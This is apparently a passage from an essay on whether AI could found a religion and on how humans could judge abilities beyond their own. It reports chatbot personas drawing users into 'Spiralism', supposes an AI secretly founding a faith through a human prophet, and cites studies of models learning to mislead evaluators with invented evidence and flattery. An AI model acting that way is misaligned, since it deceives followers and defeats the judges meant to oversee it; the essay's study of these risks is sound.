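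An AI could also answer every prayer in words, which no earlier founder could do. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has described how American evangelicals train themselves to recognise God's voice among their own thoughts. A believer in an AI wouldn't need this training, because they could ask it questions at any hour. But an AI that talks privately with every follower may tell them different things, and these private revelations could easily split the religion into many sects.

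### The second generation

The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. They had doctrine, ritual and commitment, but had to rely on converts and adopted children for new members. A superintelligence couldn't make children grow up faster, so even a very successful founder would have to wait 20 or 30 years to learn whether the second generation would keep the faith.

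An AI that founded a religion might never need a successor. Movements often split over who should succeed the founder, as the Mormons did after a mob killed Joseph Smith in 1844. But companies replace today's models after a year or two at most, and a new model may contradict what the old one taught.

### Two copies of Claude

AI systems sometimes produce religious language without being asked. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by connecting two copies of it and telling them little except that they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to thanking each other and talking about cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, emoji and blank "silence". In 200 conversations of 30 turns, "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation and "eternal" 54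 times, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic named this pattern "spiritual bliss" and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests in which the model had a specific, sometimes harmful task. The interviewer in *Claude Finds God*, a conversation with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, describes it as a sort of feedback loop. This seems apt, since each copy tends to answer warmth with a little more warmth.

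The pattern is still far from a religion. The copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings. When they could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, before they reached the spiritual part. Each conversation also started afresh, so what one pair said had no effect on the next.

### Spiralism

A similar pattern did attract followers when one side of the conversation was human. Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and found that, from April 2025, many GPT-4o users reported that their chatbot had "awakened". They often began by pasting in a "seed", a prompt that other users had written with their chatbots for this purpose. Users and their chatbot personas then posted manifestos together, set up forums and spread more seeds. Much of their writing concerned "the Spiral", a symbol of self-awareness and unity among AIs. Gizmodo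 lists other favourite words, including "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice".

Spiralism, as Lopez calls it, had several features of a religion. It had many texts, communities on Reddit and Discord, and some ritual in its elaborate greetings and titles, such as "Flamebearer" for the human partner. Some followers gave it a great deal of time and kept posting after moderators removed their messages. It had much less shared doctrine. Lopez couldn't tell how far the personas held a coherent set of beliefs in common, and she notes that they tended to make up their own protocols.

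People dispute how much of this came from the AI. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model, about half produced a persona of this kind, so human prompting explains many cases. But she suspects that GPT-4o also adopted such personas unprompted, and she thinks the personas then led users into projects that most of them would not otherwise have started. A commenter objects that she treats the texts as if they infected people. The commenter argues that people spread the texts because they believe a new kind of conscious mind wrote them, and that ignoring this belief explains as little as an account of Christianity that leaves out what Christians believe. The commenter also found the texts repulsively boring. If that is fair, their literary quality can't have won many followers, and their origin must have mattered more.

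The sameness of AI writing may have helped too. People who had never met received similar revelations, and some were upset to find that others had apparently stolen their insights. Their agreement was less impressive than agreement among independent witnesses would be, because most of them had been talking to the same model.

Lopez's guesses at the number of people involved ranged from about 2,000 to tens of thousands. Interest fell noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Some users mourned it as a friend or lover, while others went back to posting about their old hobbies. New cases continued to appear after OpenAI restored the model. The company removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and there is no good count of the remaining followers. Attachment to the chatbot often seems to have come before the beliefs, much as Lofland and Stark would have expected, but the chatbot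 was a commercial product that its maker could withdraw overnight.

### The lobster religion

On 28 January 2026, a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents, programs that use a language model to act with little supervision. Within days it had a religion called Crustafarianism. According to Fortune (2026), the religion has five key tenets and a guiding text called "The Book of Molt". One tenet is that memory is sacred, which fits programs that lose anything they haven't saved to a file. One agent's owner said the agent had designed the religion while the owner slept. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes, along with groups of posts marked by phrases such as "eternal prompt" and "amen". The paper leaves open whether these posts came from the agents' prompts or from spontaneous coordination.

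Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity on Moltbook was autonomous. The agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and one above 1 suggested human involvement. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. Li concludes that the posts that made headlines, including those about religion, came overwhelmingly from accounts with signs of human prompting. None of the six viral phenomena in the study began with a clearly autonomous agent.

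The method is clever but not conclusive. An agent that posts with a fixed probability p each time it wakes would score √(1 − p), which is always below 1, so ordinary randomness doesn't explain the large second group. But a single interruption could explain it. An agent that posted every four hours for five days, apart from one two-day break, would score about 1.4. Timing also can't show whether an owner asked for a scripture or just another post.

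Other evidence points to heavy human influence. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and an investigation that found people could post directly as any agent.

Of the agents that Li first classed as autonomous, 75.4% later disappeared from the data. We can probably infer little about their faith from this, because a security failure had shut the site down for 44 hours and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Still, it would be hard to call the remaining agents a congregation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook barely adapted to one another and that no lasting leaders emerged.

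Conversion also means less for an agent than for a person. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, explains that the software most of these agents used keeps an agent's character in an editable file named SOUL.md, which the agent loads each time it starts. An owner could make the agent a believer, or reverse the conversion, by editing one line. Lewis also examined three agents whose activity ruled out a human operator. Lewis found agents borrowing a practical method from religion. Islamic scholars judge a saying attributed to Muhammad partly by the chain of people who passed it on, and agents proposed similar chains for checking whether software was safe to install. Lewis concludes that agents tend to use human traditions as metaphors for engineering rather than as something to follow or inherit.

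### Harari's prediction

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in The Economist in April 2023 that religions have often claimed a non-human source for their holy books, and that AI could soon make the claim true. He expected to see cults and religions whose revered texts were written by AI. At Davos in January 2026 he went further, saying that AI would take over anything made of words, including religions that give authority to books. He gave Judaism as an example, saying that an AI can remember every word in every Jewish book, which no rabbi can do.

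The more modest prediction has arguably come true already, since some spiralists revere texts that ChatGPT wrote. But small groups have formed around all sorts of texts. To attract millions of followers, an AI scripture would have to matter more to its religion's growth than scriptures usually have. Christians had been meeting for about twenty years before Paul wrote the earliest of his surviving letters, and the first gospel was written later still. The Book of Mormon was published less than two weeks before its church was founded in the spring of 1830, but many of the first members were Joseph Smith's relatives and friends.

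Harari is more convincing about existing religions, which already have congregations, rituals and children raised in the faith. If believers got used to asking an AI what their scriptures require, its answers could gradually change a religion with a billion members, perhaps without anyone intending it. Knowing the texts wouldn't automatically give the AI authority, though. People accept a rabbi's ruling partly because he keeps the law himself and has to live among those he advises.

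The easiest way for an AI to found a religion may be to work secretly through a human prophet. The AI could write the doctrine, the sermons and patient replies to every doubter, while the prophet befriended followers and made personal sacrifices. Followers who didn't know about the AI couldn't reject the scripture because an AI wrote it. Historians would probably name the prophet as the founder, even if the AI had written every word.

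## How to assess abilities that exceed the judges'

People can often judge a skill better than they can perform it. A football fan who couldn't make a forty-yard pass can still recognize a good one. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, cite the psychologist David Perkins for the general rule that most people's critical abilities exceed their productive ones. If this were true at every level of ability, humans could assess any superintelligence just by looking at its work.

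A beginner watching two chess grandmasters usually can't tell who is playing better until one resigns. David Hume explained in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) why readers can have the same trouble judging literature. The parts of a great work depend on one another, and a reader whose thought is "not capacious enough" to compare them all will miss both its beauties and its faults. AI judges seem to have a similar limit. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that language models judged answers less accurately on questions where they couldn't improve a flawed answer by themselves.

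### Results that need no verdict

A weak judge can measure a strong performer when the result can be checked without taste. A beginner can read the final score of a game, and forecasts, formal proofs and donations also have results of this kind. A poem doesn't, so a human verdict is the only measure. Persuasion is in between, because researchers can count the money people give but have to ask them what they believe.

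Even a clear result leaves a lot unexplained. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that people can tell a chess program is superhuman by having it play whole games, but can't tell whether a particular move was right. Similarly, a donation total shows that a persuader succeeded, but not which sentence worked, whether it was true or whether the donors were glad afterwards.

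### Blind comparison

When there is no score, the simplest method is to show a judge two works without the authors' names and ask which is better. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how much the names matter. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better fitted a given style.

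| Labels on the passages | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the authorship labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3. The AI judges had the same bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. Hiding authorship would therefore be more important with AI judges than with human ones.

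A blind comparison can show which work the judges prefer, but a tie is hard to interpret. The two works may be equally good, or the judges may be unable to tell which is better. A literary test could include pairs in which the better work is already fairly certain, and count a tie only if the judges chose correctly in those pairs.

### Panels of experts

The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique in 1982. Several experts rate a set of works independently, using their own sense of what is creative. *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012) explains that the experts need no explicit criteria and may not know why they find a work creative, as long as they agree that it is. Kaufman and colleagues say that agreement typically exceeds 0.70 and often reaches the 0.90s, with 1 being perfect agreement.

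These figures describe the reliability of a panel's average. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of k raters together is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes 80 trained raters scoring people who were speaking a foreign language. For fluency, a single rater's reliability was only 0.37. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten such raters would reach 0.85 and all 80 about 0.98. If the judges of a prize were only as reliable as these raters, one judge's decision would depend largely on chance, but a panel of ten would be fairly dependable.

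Adding judges to a panel doesn't help if they apply the wrong standard. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten published poets and 106 students to rate 205 short science-fiction poems. For panels of ten, agreement was 0.80 among the poets and 0.58 among the students. Agreement reached 0.94 when all the students were pooled, but the standard they shared was different from the poets'. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.22, and correcting for the remaining noise would raise this to only about 0.25.

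The poets could also be wrong. In 1890, Emily Dickinson's first editors and other experts might well have agreed that her rhymes needed correcting. Kaufman and colleagues accept that later generations may revise experts' judgments, especially of work that changes a field. A panel can therefore identify excellent work of a familiar type, but its low rating of very unfamiliar work is much weaker evidence that the work is bad.

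### Looking for contradictions

People who can't tell whether an answer is right can sometimes see that two answers can't both be right. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri and colleagues turned this into a general method. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the system's answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

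"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human, contradicts itself. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning if neither side can castle, so Leela should rate the resulting positions equally. It rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and its ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 cases (0.09%). In a position from a master game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had made that move. An amateur can see that these two judgments conflict. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced such failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

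Consistency checks can find mistakes but can't establish excellence. A game-playing program that called every position a draw would pass them all. Researchers could check a persuasive AI by having it argue both for and against a policy and comparing the facts it cites. If it gives two different crime rates for the same city and year, at least one is false. Poems offer less to check because a poet may contradict himself on purpose.

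### Judges with AI assistants

An AI could read a thousand-page proof and point to the one step that fails, so a mathematician would need to check only that step. This might work in criticism as well. Hume observed that many people who perceive beauty only faintly can enjoy a fine passage once somebody points it out. This kind of help is fairly safe because the judge can check what the AI says.

Assistance is riskier when the AI decides what the judge should look for. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced human raters chose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92.0% of the time when people had written the criteria and 61.0% when Google's Gemini had written them. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini's accuracy as a judge fell from 83.0% to 54.0% with the same change. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to be chance.

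Several studies from 2026 also found that AI judges make serious errors when they work alone. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for usefulness, compared with 2490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means a human review would win about one comparison in 280,000. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), the AI judge gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality, among other qualities, although it didn't know who had written the stories. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that no AI grader matched experts' exact marks for people's mathematical solutions more than 38% of the time. Some graders gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there.

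AI judges do better in other settings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. *LitBench* (2025) found that the strongest general models nearly matched judges trained on readers' votes for stories, but it is unclear what those votes reflect besides quality. In *SAGE* (2026), AI judges of literature agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but the test didn't compare models from different families, which might share fewer habits. As with the students and the poets, the agreement may come from a shared mistake.

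### Survival over time

Hume thought the standard of taste was the joint verdict of good critics, people with strong sense, delicate feeling, much practice, experience comparing many works, and no prejudice. He admitted that such people are rare and hard to identify. But readers can also look at which works last. In Hume's time, readers in Paris and London still admired Homer, who had pleased audiences in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier.

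He gives two reasons not to trust a first reading. A "flutter or hurry of thought" hides how the parts fit together, and some florid, superficial writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. Both are serious worries about the blind tests of AI poems, in which people rated a poem minutes after first reading it.

But waiting doesn't always settle the matter quickly. Almost seventy years after John Bunyan's death, Hume wrote that anyone who ranked him with Joseph Addison would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain. Hume thought Addison was obviously superior, but today *The Pilgrim's Progress* has far more readers than Addison's essays. Survival also depends on schools, publishers and luck, and a good poem that nobody kept can't be recognized later.

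### When the work persuades its judge

All of these methods except measured outcomes rely on somebody's opinion, which a very persuasive system could change, even unintentionally, without doing better work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people three minutes to check the models' answers against a long text. In one version of the experiment, training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, although the model had barely become more accurate. It had learned to select or invent evidence for its answers. People given more time might have noticed, but judges of superhuman work will often be short of time.

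In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, people followed the AI that was always wrong 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with getting people to follow the AI.

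Judges can also mistake presentation for quality. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong mathematical solutions, and all 14 AI judges it tested were prone to give them higher marks. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models accepted a casual but confident objection 84.5% of the time, whether or not it was right.

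Three safeguards follow fairly directly:

- **Hidden authorship.** The date should be hidden as well as the name. Mariorivad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, found that two AI judges favoured answers labelled as new or as an expert's, without acknowledging that the labels had influenced them.
- **No contact between author and judge.** The judge should get the work without a covering letter, commentary or reply to criticism. In a test of persuasion, the target has to talk to the persuader, so somebody else must record the result.
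- **Delayed ratings.** Most of the effect of talking to an AI had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again months later. A judge who still admires a poem after a year is less likely to be reacting to a first impression.

Jones and colleagues' results suggest that judges also need practice with feedback. None of this fully protects them from being manipulated by a poem, because poems are partly meant to move their readers. If a superintelligence wrote lines that everyone loved for reasons nobody could explain, it would be hard to say whether it had manipulated its readers or written very well.

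### Removing the advantage of speed

A test for a difference in kind has to compare equal numbers of minds producing equal amounts of work, and give people so much time that more wouldn't help them. The amount of work has to include discarded attempts, which are easy to overlook. If the quality of a writer's poems follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above that writer's usual level, which is a large advantage over someone's only attempt.

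The researchers should also choose beforehand the smallest lead that would matter. A result is evidence for a new kind of ability if the estimated lead is at least that large and its whole plausible range is above zero. It is evidence against one if the whole range is below the chosen lead. Any other result leaves the question open. Without this third category, readers could mistake a small, noisy study for evidence that no difference exists.

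### A test for persuasion

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a slowed-down AI tied with coached debaters, and its lead was plausibly between −1.7 and +1.6 points. If three points is the smallest lead that matters, this result counts against a new kind of ability in the systems they tested. But nobody had looked for the AI's best strategy in short messages, and the study measured changes in attitude.

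A better test would measure a repeated choice. Researchers would pay each participant £5 a month for six months, on top of a participation fee, and let them give any share of it to a charity. At the start, each participant would exchange six messages with either an AI or a professional fundraiser, without knowing which. Both persuaders would have the same facts about the participant, a limit of 55 words per message and the same delay before replying. Beforehand, both would have the same number of practice conversations and learn how much each listener gave. A separate group of fundraisers would compete in teams, using prepared paragraphs, against an AI writing at its normal speed and length. This would show how much humans gain from greater output.

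The test would measure the share of the sixth payment that people gave away, after monthly reminders that they could change their minds. If the AI beat the best human group by five percentage points under the equal limits, and did so again with a second charity, that would be evidence of a new kind of persuasive ability. If the estimated range for its lead fell wholly below five points, that would be evidence against one. If the AI led only at its normal speed and length, its lead would come from throughput. Even a clear win would fall far short of showing superpersuasion, because most people don't mind giving to charity.

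### A test for a poem

Forty accomplished poets would each have six months to write one poem of up to forty lines on any subject. Forty separate runs of the AI would do the same. Each run could produce 100 drafts but would have to choose its own entry, since a human editor might supply taste the AI lacked. Leaving the subject open matters because finding something worth writing about is part of the skill.

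One panel would pick the ten best poems by the AI and the ten best by humans, and a second panel of twenty poets and critics would compare them in pairs. The second panel's members would work independently, without names, dates or rubrics. They would give verdicts immediately, after a month and after a year, and only the last would decide the result. The poems they compared would also include obscure ones by major poets and others by those poets' forgotten contemporaries. If the panel couldn't tell these two groups apart, the test would be void, because a tie between the AI and the humans wouldn't be evidence about the ability of either.

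If the panel preferred the AI's poems in at least 60% of comparisons, and the plausible range for the true rate lay entirely above 50%, that would be evidence of a new kind of ability. A range entirely below 60% would be evidence against it. Distinguishing 60% from an even split takes about 200 independent comparisons. Twenty judges' verdicts on the same poems are not fully independent, so the researchers would need to repeat the contest with new poems. They should also repeat it with poets who have a full year to write, to see whether more time closes the gap.

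Having a panel of poets compare poems without knowing who wrote them would test whether an AI can outdo good living poets in their colleagues' opinion. It couldn't establish that a poem is great, because that depends on later poets and readers. Nor could the panel judge a poem as testimony, since that requires knowing who wrote it.

### A test for a religious movement

Religions are much harder to test, and it would be wrong to trick people into giving years of their lives to one. Researchers could instead recruit 2,400 volunteers who want to join a new weekly community with its own texts, rituals and rules, tell them all that an AI may have designed it, and randomly assign them to eighty groups of thirty strangers. An AI would design forty of the communities, and experienced clergy and organisers, given a year to prepare, would design the other forty. Every group would get the same budget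 and number of hours with a human leader. If the AI exchanged private messages with members, the other groups would need a human adviser who wrote to their members equally often.

After two years, the researchers would withdraw the money, the leaders and the AI. Three years later, they would count how many groups still met, how many unpaid hours members gave and how many newcomers the members had brought. Each group should count as a single observation, because one popular member's departure can lead the others to leave. If half of the human-designed groups and 80% of the AI-designed ones survived, a study with forty groups of each kind would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A survival rate 30 percentage points higher for the AI-designed groups would be evidence of a new kind of ability in founding communities, while an uncertainty range wholly below 30 points would be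 evidence against it.

A community that lasts five years may still not be a religion, and this test could not show whether members' children would keep the faith. Real movements could provide larger-scale evidence, but researchers would have to register them at the beginning. If people create ten thousand creeds with chatbots and one attracts a million followers, studying only that one would make AI look better at founding religions than it is.

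It takes at least a few decades to test whether a faith lasts into a second generation or a poem keeps its reputation, and the judges may change in that time. Readers in 2076 may have learned to read from AI tutors and grown up on stories that AI wrote for them, and some may have said AI-written prayers since childhood. If they love a poem that an AI wrote in 2026, it will be hard to tell whether the poem was ahead of its first readers or AI had taught later readers to like it. Human poets have always shaped their readers' taste too, but never for so many readers at once or from such an early age.
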